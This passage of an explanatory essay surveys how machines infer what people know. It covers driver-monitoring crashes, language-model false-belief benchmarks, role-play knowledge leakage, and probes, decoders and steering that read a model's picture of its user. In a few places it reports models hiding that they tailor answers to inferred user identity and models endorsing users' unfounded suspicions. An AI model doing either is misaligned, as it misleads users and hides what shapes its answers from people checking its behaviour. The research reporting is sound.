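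Better cameras would probably not have helped much. Even with perfect information about the objects and the person's position and route, the robot's error was still 0.36 metres. Some of this error came from the simulator, which produced an error of just under 0.25 metres even when nothing in the house had moved.

The simulated person noticed everything in view and matched objects the same way the robot did. The experiment therefore tested whether the robot could work out what was in front of someone, but not whether a real person would have noticed it. Someone looking for their phone can walk past their keys without seeing them, but the robot would still record that they now know where the keys are. Zhu and colleagues' maze experiment had the same limitation, because its simulated agents forgot things in exactly the way the observer assumed.

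Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but they did not test what the people around it knew. They note that nobody has collected such data in a realistic home or workplace. They also suggest replacing "seen" or "not seen" with a probability that depends on the viewing angle and how long the object was visible.

The researchers also used the two maps to decide what the robot should tell the person. The robot listed the objects whose positions the person seemed to have wrong, and a language model chose the ones relevant to an activity such as making a sandwich. With the researchers' preferred approach, 77% of the objects the robot mentioned were relevant, but it mentioned only 41% of the relevant ones. They preferred this approach because they expected people to find irrelevant reminders more annoying than omitted ones.

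### Driver monitoring on the road

Some cars already track a driver's gaze to check whether they are paying attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford cars that were steering and controlling their own speed. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel but had to keep watching the road, and a camera system was meant to warn them if they looked away for too long. In both crashes, the car hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 miles per hour, with no recorded braking or steering by the driver or the car.

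The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in driver monitoring. A brief glance at the road reset the warning timer, so a driver could look away most of the time without triggering an alert. Before the San Antonio crash, the driver had repeatedly looked at the infotainment system, with only minimal glances at the road. The system also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held in the line of sight to the road, which would have allowed the driver in the Philadelphia crash to use her phone without getting a warning.

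These crashes also had other causes. The Philadelphia driver was speeding and impaired by substance use, and both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' emergency braking could handle. CarPro's *NTSB cites driver inattention in BlueCruise fatal crashes* reports Ford's reply that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures. But a system can work as designed and still not reliably show what a driver has noticed.

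Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the European Union must have a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On* reports that the system must respond within 6 seconds at 20 to 49 km/h, and within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. The rules limit how long a driver can look away, but do not require the car to work out whether the driver has noticed or understood anything.

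In the test-track experiments described in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag in their path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

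The researchers concluded that these drivers did not understand that they needed to act. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the object but wrongly projected what the car would do about it. A camera that checked only whether their eyes were on the road would have given no warning.

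## Tests of language models on who knows what

Sensor data rarely record what the person noticed. Researchers who test language models as observers have mostly avoided this problem by using stories like Sally and Anne's, in which the writer decides what each character knows.

### From false-belief stories to games

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 answered 93% of false-belief stories correctly in an early test by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, and compares this to a nine-year-old's performance. The models' training data might have included similar stories, so for a 2024 paper a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

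In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that small alterations could undo this success. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that this changed what she believed. One reply was that language models have never seen a transparent bag, so the failure might reflect a poor understanding of transparency rather than of beliefs. That may be right, but an observer who doesn't know which materials people can see through will still misjudge what they know.

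Today's leading models match people on many of these tests, although small changes of format can still cause them to make mistakes, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites Trott and colleagues, who tested 41 open-weight models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge. Models may not need a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds to track what a character knows. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found evidence that models use a general ability to detect that a representation no longer matches the world.

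Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced the familiar plot with a game. Two players, each run by a language model, have to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. Suppose one is a baker and the other a carpenter, and the words are "flour", "hammer", "apron" and "music". The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both players know both professions, they should pick "apron", which suits both.
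- If the baker knows about the carpenter but not vice versa, they should pick "hammer". The carpenter has no reason to think of flour, and the baker has to allow for that.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should pick "music", which has nothing to do with either.

The players were always told which of these situations they were in. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two. When one player knew more, most of the 14 models made the expected choice in only 20–30% of games, usually because the player who knew more didn't account for the other's ignorance. When neither knew, players mostly picked the word for their own profession, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew.

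Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model of its class in the study, so the results don't show how comparable models would have done. The expected answers also come from the researchers' argument about ideal players, and it isn't obvious that two people would settle on "music".

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues compared models with people in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026). Players had to make another character believe something specific by moving objects and directing people, without talking the character into it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks. It was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, but it was less robust when the context changed.

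### Saying what someone knows and acting on it

A model can correctly state what a character knows and then ignore it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
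2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

All the answers follow from Mary being unable to see into the closed can. She doesn't know about the mould, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable. A model contradicts itself if it answers that she doesn't know about the mould but predicts that she will report it.

Many models did well on questions about what a character was aware of but much worse on questions about what the character would do. GPT-4o mini answered 93.0% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 40.6% of the behaviour questions and 22.3% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. Scores this far below chance mean that the model tended to answer as if the character had all the information given to the model. In results that Gu and colleagues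 added later, GPT-5 scored above 95% on awareness and at least 30 percentage points lower on behaviour. The best score on behaviour was 84.1%, from o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering.

The question about reasonableness is the weakest test of the three, because a model may label the purchase unreasonable based on how it turned out. Wrong answers to the question about behaviour are harder to excuse. Still, a story that opens with mouldy crisps usually returns to them, so a model trained on stories may predict that Mary will discover the mould.

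In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks. Several agents run by language models share a simulated house. Each has private information and may be limited in which rooms it can enter and how many messages it can send. To finish the task, the agents must work out who needs to be told what. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what another one knows. They kept only tasks that the agents could complete when all of them had all the information, so a failure is unlikely to be due only to practical difficulties such as finding the right cupboard.

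The table gives the percentage of single attempts in which four of the seven models completed the task and answered the question correctly.

| Model | Standard: acted | Standard: answered | Hard: acted | Hard: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

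Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three of its attempts, whereas the models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. The 45% figure did not require three correct answers in a row, but the gap on the hard tasks is still large when both are scored on the same measure.

More importantly, the method used to create the hard set favours tasks that are difficult to complete, rather than tasks with difficult questions. A program wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. On the standard set, both Gemini models acted correctly more often than they answered correctly. The results therefore don't support a general rule that models can say what others know but can't use that knowledge.

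### Characters who know too much

The same gap appears when a language model speaks as a character in a game. The game gives the model a record of where everyone is, who can hear whom and which languages each character knows, so the model has more information than the character. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A character who doesn't speak Spanish overhears them. When a companion asks what they said, the character mentions a mirror in the warehouse.

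A character might also name the right place by luck. To allow for this, Zhang wrote two versions of each of 480 scenes, which differ only in the hidden object and where it is. One version might have the mirror in the warehouse and the other a wallet in the garage. The measure, called net use, is:

net use = share of replies that name a detail from their own version − share that name one from the other version

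A model that always guesses "the warehouse" is right in one version and wrong in the other, so its guesses cancel out. Net use reaches 100 percentage points if every reply uses the hidden fact from its own version and none uses the fact from the other version.

Zhang separated four ways in which a character can miss something. The table gives the average for 11 open-weight models on 96 scenes with newly invented characters.

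| What the character could not do | Example | Net use (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hear | Speech out of earshot | 74.7 |
| Understand | Speech in an unknown language | 35.6 |
| See | An action out of sight | 60.6 |
| Receive | A private message to someone else | 72.0 |

The differences between rows depend partly on wording. In an earlier set of scenes, net use for foreign speech was 66.7 points when the record only listed the languages the character knew. Adding a sentence saying that the character did not speak the language lowered net use by 32.7 points.

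Misreading the record explains little of this. Zhang separately asked each model whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models were right in at least 87% of scenes, and net use in the scenes they got right was still 68.4 points. Some replies contradicted themselves, with a character saying that he couldn't understand a word and then mentioning a parking lot.

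Most of the proprietary models did far better. When the record only listed the character's languages, net use was:

| Model | Net use (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 |

When the character could understand the speech, all six used it in about 99% of replies, so they did not achieve the earlier result by saying nothing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell to 3.0 points when Zhang let it reason for longer, but extra reasoning did little for most of the open-weight models.

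A model can score well in one format and poorly in another. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, went from 0 to 62 points on unheard speech when Zhang changed only the layout of the record. Changing the layout, instructions, character description and question together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

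Zhang's explanation is that fiction often tells the reader what a character has missed, so a model that has learned from fiction continues the scene using all the information in it, including what the character doesn't know. In support, models told to write the line as the scene's author revealed nearly as much of this information as models playing the character. Nickerson explains the human curse of knowledge differently, arguing that people start from what they know themselves and adjust too little for what others know. When asked about the character's ignorance, the models usually answered correctly.

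The most effective remedy was to give the model only what the character could perceive. For instance, a remark that Alex seemed to be putting something away replaced the description of a hidden action. Average net use across the four rows of the first table fell from 60.7 points to zero, and characters still used what they were entitled to know. But this works because the game already has a correct record of what each character can perceive. An assistant dealing with real people has no such record and would have to infer what they can perceive.

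### Inverse planning with a language model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, use a language model to do part of that inference and a calculation to do the rest. Their method builds on Bayesian theory of mind. Baker and colleagues had to specify by hand which beliefs and desires the hungry student might have, whereas AutoToM works out for itself what to include for each new question:

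1. The language model reads the story and lists what an observer could see, such as the state of the world and what the person did and said, in order.
2. It proposes the simplest model of the person that could answer the question, using only the latest moment in the story.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden quantity, such as what the person believes or wants, and the program discards the unlikely ones.
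4. It estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely someone with this belief and this goal would be to act in this way. The program combines the estimates by Bayes' rule.
5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program tries adding another hidden quantity and keeps the one that helps most. If none helps enough, it brings in an earlier moment and repeats the process.

The program decides whether an addition is worthwhile by calculating:

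utility = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of hidden quantities)

Uncertainty here is entropy, which is zero when the program assigns all the probability to one answer and highest when every answer is equally likely. The constant α sets the size of the penalty for making the model more complicated.

In one of the paper's examples, a florist called Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. The task is to infer whether she believes they are fresh. The first model includes the roses and what she may have seen of them, but not what she did, and its answer is uncertain. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 that she thinks they are fresh. If she would use them with probability 0.9 if she thought so and 0.1 if she knew about the damage, including her action raises the estimate to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04),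 or about 0.93. The entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.36, so the larger model is better unless the penalty for its extra complexity exceeds 0.61.

The researchers compared AutoToM with the language model it runs on, GPT-4o, on five sets of questions. They also tested SimToM, which prompts GPT-4o to take the character's perspective before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

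| Questions | GPT-4o | With perspective-taking | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (stories like Sally and Anne's) | 77.0 | 79.9 | 88.3 |
| BigToM (everyday stories like Kavya's) | 82.4 | 77.5 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA (people searching a home) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM (people interacting) | 63.6 | 47.6 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about others' beliefs) | 50.0 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| Average | 63.4 | 65.4 | 80.9 |

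AutoToM gained most where the observer had to follow a long series of actions and least on short everyday stories, which GPT-4o already handled fairly well. It also came close to a version that used models of the person written by the researchers, which averaged 82.7%. Choosing which moments to include also mattered, because using only the last one lost important evidence and using all of them took more computation and lowered accuracy.

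One weakness is that the program stops when it is certain, even if it is wrong. If GPT-4o badly misjudges how a florist would behave, each addition to the model may only make the program more confident of a wrong answer. The researchers report that the probabilities can be inaccurate when several possibilities are similar, and that the program sometimes overlooks a relevant belief or goal. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors may benefit less from the extra structure.

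In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) reached 81.3% on the home searches by combining inverse planning with a smaller model trained on such searches, but people scored 93.0%.

### Correcting a false belief only when it matters

An assistant also has to decide whether a false belief is worth correcting. *Beyond Words* (2026) argues that theory of mind should be judged by whether it helps resolve differences between what a user believes and what is true. But users would find it tiresome to be told about every such difference.

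In *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a robot watches a simulated home and should act only when someone's false belief or unstated goal is holding up their task. In one scenario, David is wrong about where the apple is. The robot should do nothing while he is busy with something else, but should fetch the apple from the refrigerator when he looks for it and can't find it.

| System | Stepped in at the right time | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
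|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |

The high scores for staying silent mean little on their own, because a model can get them by never acting. OneThinker, a model designed for reasoning about video, never acted, so it scored perfectly whenever no help was needed.

MindClaw, the researchers' own system, records people's beliefs separately from the facts, as Kolb and colleagues' robot does, and consults both before deciding whether to act. Without the record of beliefs, it completed no tasks. With the record but without a set of rules that the researchers had drawn from earlier successes and failures, it completed only 3.1% of tasks, so keeping track of beliefs was not enough.

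These scores measure more than the ability to infer beliefs. A robot that correctly infers what David thinks will still fail if it misses something in the video, acts too late or chooses the wrong sequence of movements. Gemini 3.1 Pro never stepped in at the right time in this test, but it made almost no mistakes in the first two versions of the word game, where the prompt specified who knew what.

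### When the evidence comes ready-made

This contrast supports a common objection to written tests, which is that the author of a story has already selected what matters. A reader learns in two sentences that the crisps are mouldy and that Mary has picked up the can. A shop assistant would have to pick Mary out among the other customers and wonder whether she had noticed anything wrong. High scores on stories could therefore overstate how well a model would do when it has to observe events itself.

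A test story can leave the model to infer what a character knows. Gu and colleagues avoided words such as "see" and "notice", so a model had to work out that Mary couldn't see the mould. This makes the inference less obvious, but the writer still chose which facts to include. Video addresses this problem better in principle, but in the AutoToM experiments on home searches and interactions, the researchers turned the video into text before any of the systems reasoned about it.

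*Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (2026) tested whether models could find patterns in people's behaviour by showing them players' choices over several rounds of simple games. The models did not detect statistical patterns in the choices, and their predictions did not improve with more rounds. Unlike people, they also could not identify a player's motives and use them to predict that player's choices in a new situation. This is direct evidence for the objection, although it concerns motives more than knowledge.

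The right answer is harder to know when a test doesn't use text. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network to infer from pedestrians' routes which of 24 places they believed were open. They used simulated pedestrians because records of real journeys don't include what people believed. They point out that without that information, nobody could tell whether a program had inferred a belief or only learned something correlated with it.

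In games with hidden roles, researchers don't need to label anyone's beliefs, because the rules determine who wins. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three such games, in which players must work out one another's roles from what they say. Its win rate against a much stronger model rose from 33% to 81%. In three games it had not trained on, its win rate rose only from 39% to 54%, so much of the improvement may have been specific to the games it trained on.

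The objection is weaker for chatbots, which often have only a written account to go on, but the person who wrote it may be mistaken. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (November 2026) describes a way to test this, in which a simulated character with a hidden motive interacts with others, one of whom represents the user. That user recounts what happened to an AI assistant, which has to infer the motive. The researchers assigned the motive, so they know the right answer.

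Researchers tested 12 models and released more than 20,000 examples, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026). The models were clearly more accurate when they saw the whole interaction than when they saw only the user's account, and a biased account lowered accuracy further. A user might complain that a colleague was targeting her when the colleague was trying to help. In some cases, models endorsed such suspicions without evidence.

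The models did better when they saw the whole interaction than when they relied on the user's account. This comparison matters because a simulated character might not act on its assigned motive clearly enough for anybody to infer it. The better results show that some of the evidence was there and that the user's account had lost or distorted it. Asking the user more questions did not reliably recover it. The models tended to stay consistent with what they had already said, so a longer conversation could reinforce the original mistake.

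## Reading a language model's picture of its user from its internals

An AI assistant that has misjudged its user would be easier to correct if people could see what it had inferred about them, but its replies may not reveal this. In tests for *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that leading models changed their behaviour according to what they inferred about who the user was, but rarely mentioned it. Other researchers have tried to examine an AI system's internals to read its user model, which is what it has inferred about the person it is talking to. In this research, the AI system is the observed agent, although it is also observing a person.

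Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about a new drug for her mother and doesn't mention her job. Three things are easy to confuse:

- **Who the user is.** She is a nurse.
- **What the model believes about her.** It may have taken her for a layperson. "Believes" here means that it has made an inference that shapes its answers.
- **What she knows.** She may know a great deal about drugs in general and nothing about this one.

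If a language model represents a nurse as a layperson, a researcher's instrument that reads "layperson" has measured the model's picture of her correctly, even though that picture is wrong. Even a reading of "nurse" doesn't show whether she knows the safe dose.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe the main list, the residual stream, as a running sum to which every layer adds its results. These numbers are among the model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model used in several of these studies, the list has 4,096 numbers for each piece of text at each layer.

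A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Imagine a model with only two activations, h₁ and h₂, and a probe for whether the user is an expert:

z = 1.5h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, and probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the activations are 2 and 1, z is 1.5 and the probe gives a probability of 0.82. Researchers find the weights by fitting the probe to activations from many conversations in which they know the answer.

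A good probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations, which is called steering, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the example, they could subtract 1.5 from the first activation and add 1 to the second. The new values are 0.5 and 2, and the probe's estimate falls to 0.15. If the model then starts explaining basic terms, as it would for a beginner, that is evidence that it uses the information. The fall in the probe's estimate is not evidence of this, because the researchers chose the change to produce it.

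### The dashboard and the words behind it

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used these tools to build a dashboard that showed people what a chatbot had inferred about them and let them change it. Their probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A second set of probes, which they used for steering, had accuracies of 0.91 to 0.96.

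GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, producing between 2,900 and 4,500 for each attribute. A language model told to play a wealthy user will probably mention expensive things. In a talk, Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's creators, described the probe classifying a user as wealthy after the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" She asked whether the probe had picked up a fact about the user or only about the words.

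To test how much could be inferred from the words alone, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on weighted counts of the words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations. The classifier had no access to the chatbot's activations and no prior training on language.

| Attribute | Probe for reading | Probe for steering | Wording only | Wording of user's turns only |
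|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The classifier did about as well as the probes for reading and slightly better than those for steering. It did just as well without the chatbot's replies, so the clues were in what the simulated users wrote. Some of these clues were probably habits of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 for the three attributes he could test.

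Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that the chatbot has a user model, but that they do not show that it lacks one either. A chatbot has only the user's words to go on, so if it did infer that the Rolls-Royce owner was wealthy, it would use the same clue as the word counter. Settling the question would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

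Probes can pass a test of this kind. Garg also re-examined research by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on whether models represent the truth of a statement. They trained probes on statements about which of two numbers was larger or smaller, then tested them on statements about how to translate Spanish words. What a word counter learns from the first set is useless for the second, and Garg's scored 0.49, which is no better than chance. The probes scored 0.97. He expresses such results as the share of the possible improvement over wording that a probe achieves:

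(probe − wording) / (1 − wording) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

For the dashboard, wording alone scores so highly that almost no improvement is possible. A difference of a point or two would change this figure greatly, so Garg compares the accuracies directly.

His method doesn't test whether a model uses what a probe reads, so evidence from steering has to be judged separately. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues that covered several open-weight chatbots, reports consistent evidence of directions in the activations that correspond to inferences about the user. Few people outside research have been able to look at such inferences for themselves. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) found that most interfaces to models' internals are for expert auditors (*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*).

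### Using the model's belief as the ground truth

Another limitation of the dashboard's probes is that Chen and colleagues trained them to predict the attribute each simulated user was supposed to have. If the chatbot had mistaken a young user for an old one, a probe that output "old" would have counted as wrong, even though it matched the chatbot's belief about the user.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the AI research organisation Transluce, avoid this in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* by inferring what the model believes from how it answers later questions. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model recommends an office in Tokyo, it has evidently assumed that the user lives in Japan. Another language model reads the answers and judges which attribute the first model assumed. Choi and colleagues call the result a revealed belief.

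This method has its own difficulties, because a question can suggest an answer. When the researchers asked Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For real conversations, they found only two requests that worked well, one for a Wikipedia-style summary and one for an obituary. Both worked only for gender, and only with Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller of their two models. The researchers kept the conversations in which both requests revealed the same belief about the user's gender.

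The researchers trained a single decoder rather than a separate probe for each attribute. The decoder is a copy of the language model that takes another copy's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language, such as which nationality the model assigns to the user. In one training prompt, the instruction states that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat each day. The researchers kept an example only if the model's answer reflected the instruction, which left about 79,000 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 110,000 for the 70B version.

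The decoder received only the activations from the user's question. A question about calories doesn't reveal how often someone exercises, so a word counter given the same question would have had little evidence to use. This only partly answers Garg's objection, because the instruction stated the attribute plainly. The model had to carry that information forward but did not have to infer it from subtle clues.

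In a harder test, using conversations with real people, the smaller model's decoder predicted the user's true gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the belief revealed by the model's behaviour 73% of the time, and predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on people's true gender. The decoder was therefore more accurate about the model's belief than about the user, as intended.

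When asked directly, the larger model gave the user's true gender only 26% of the time if it could answer freely and 6% if it had to choose from a list, compared with 47% for the decoder. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking models what they believe may become less reliable as they become more capable. But 47% is still a poor score for finding out a user's gender. The wording of the requests also biased the larger model's revealed beliefs too much for the researchers to use them, so it isn't clear how well the decoder read that model.

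### When the reading changes but the behaviour does not

Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the model by adjusting its activations step by step until the decoder gave a new answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland. They then checked whether the model behaved as if the user came from Lebanon.

Researchers compared a decoder that received activations from every layer of the model with one that received them from a single middle layer. The two read the model about equally well, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer either. The researchers could also get either decoder to report a new answer, but the model's behaviour generally changed to match only with the first. With the second, the model behaved much as before even when the decoder reported a new belief.

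The researchers also changed individual neurons. They had identified 14 that strongly affected whether the model gave the user's country as France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. For a simulated user who says he can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi stew, turning up the France neurons made the model more likely to write "France" in his biography, and the decoder's reading shifted in the same direction. This is better evidence than the first kind of steering provides, because the researchers found the neurons without using the decoder and had not trained the decoder on such changes.

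Transluce has since taken the approach further in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) by training two programs together, one to compress a model's activations and one to predict the model's behaviour from the compressed version.

### A user in 128 numbers

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, also use the model's own beliefs as the ground truth, but obtain them by asking it. Their method looks for a small part of the activations that is enough to reproduce the answers:

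1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income, education and emotional state. The researchers vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the probabilities the model gives to each option.
2. They take the 4,096 activations, h, at the end of the conversation from one layer. They multiply them by a table of weights, A, to get a list of 128 numbers, v = Ah. This is the user vector.
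3. A second copy of the model gets a question about the user without having seen the conversation. The researchers convert the user vector back to full size with another table of weights, B, and add the result, Bv, to this copy's activations.
4. They adjust A and B to bring the second copy's answers closer to the first's. The model itself never changes.

The second copy has no other information about the user, so it can match the first only if the vector contains what it needs. The researchers measure the mismatch on each question by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where b is the probability that the original model gave an option and c is the probability that the second copy gave it:

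mismatch = sum over all options of b × ln(b / c)

If the original model gives a 0.8 probability that the user went to university and the copy gives 0.5, the mismatch is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. The mismatch is zero when both give the same probability.

Holmov and colleagues trained the tables on about 50,000 conversations and prompts. Probes on the user vector then predicted the model's beliefs almost as well as probes on all 4,096 activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the macro-F1 score, which weights each option equally, was 0.67 with the user vector, 0.70 with all activations and 0.32 with random vectors.

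For the causal test, the researchers calculated the average user vector for each of two groups, such as users the model took for men and users it took for women. They added the difference between the averages to the activations for a user in the first group and asked the questions again. They tested 86 changes, with 50 conversations for each. The table shows how often the answer changed when they steered with the user vector, the raw activations or a random direction.

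| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The advantage was by far the largest in Llama. In Qwen, more than a quarter of answers changed even when the researchers pushed the activations in a random direction, so a changed answer was weaker evidence of a changed belief.

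Part of the advantage comes from the experiment's design. Holmov and colleagues trained B to influence answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and also used those questions as the test. Steering with the raw activations involved no such training. The researchers give examples of steering changing freely written text, such as the main character of a story or a film recommendation, but the 78% doesn't cover such text.

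Steering was also imprecise. In Llama, changing one attribute also changed an average of 37% of answers about the other 12. This is more than the 21% of intended changes that steering with raw activations achieved. Some of these side effects may reflect the model's own associations, such as one between wealth and education. Inside the models, the directions for the user's intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and style of interaction were nearly the same. Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's inference about a user's intent affects whether it refuses a request.

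### Stated cues and ordinary conversation

A model may represent a user differently when she describes herself than when it has to infer what she is like. To test this, Holmov and colleagues wrote 15,000 prompts that opened with a statement such as "I don't have much money" and continued with an unrelated task, then trained probes on Llama's activations for them. The probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.43 on ordinary conversations, where chance was about 0.34. Probes trained on the ordinary conversations scored 0.70 there and 0.72 on the prompts with self-descriptions.

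The drop from 0.99 to 0.43 is large, but the scoring changed along with the data. On the prompts, probes were scored against the attribute the user had stated, while on the conversations they were scored against the model's stated belief about the user. Some of the drop could therefore have come from differences between the model's beliefs and users' descriptions of themselves, or from the model's answers being unreliable. Still, we can't assume that a probe that works on users who state their income will also work on those who don't.

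The models' answers were not very stable. For each model, between 22% and 28% of the reworded or reordered questions got a different answer from the majority one. Averaging reduces this problem, but it can't correct for a belief that the model acts on but doesn't report when asked. Choi and colleagues suspected the larger Llama of having such a belief.

Even a perfect reading of these beliefs would reveal little about the users themselves. Llama's answer for education was "university" for 94% of the conversations and prompts. Nobody checked these answers, and the researchers note that they may be inaccurate or stereotyped. They also decoded the average user vector to find the models' default picture of a user. For all three models, this was a middle-income European man with no political leanings and no harmful intent, though the models' confidence was high only for the lack of harmful intent.

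### Recovering a user model from behaviour alone

Probes, decoders and user vectors need access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders for their leading systems. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees only what an assistant says and does. In the experiments, the user model is the information about a person that the assistant has kept from earlier conversations, such as notes or a profile. It is stored outside the language model, so the researchers can look up what it contains.

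Their observer is an outsider whom the assistant deals with on the user's behalf, such as a restaurant booking service. It isn't allowed to ask what the assistant remembers, so a program called UMPeek looks at how the assistant makes choices that a request left open. If UMPeek asks for a restaurant and the assistant suggests only vegetarian ones, the user may be vegetarian, or those restaurants may be popular. UMPeek repeats the request to see whether the pattern persists, then changes the task, perhaps by asking about catering. If the assistant again chooses vegetarian food without being asked to, that is stronger evidence that the user is vegetarian. A meat-heavy menu would be evidence against it, unless the request had specified meat.

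Changing the task serves the same purpose as the warehouse manager's sign. UMPeek chooses each new request based on which explanations have not been ruled out, and it reports a claim only if some visible choice supports it and none contradicts it.

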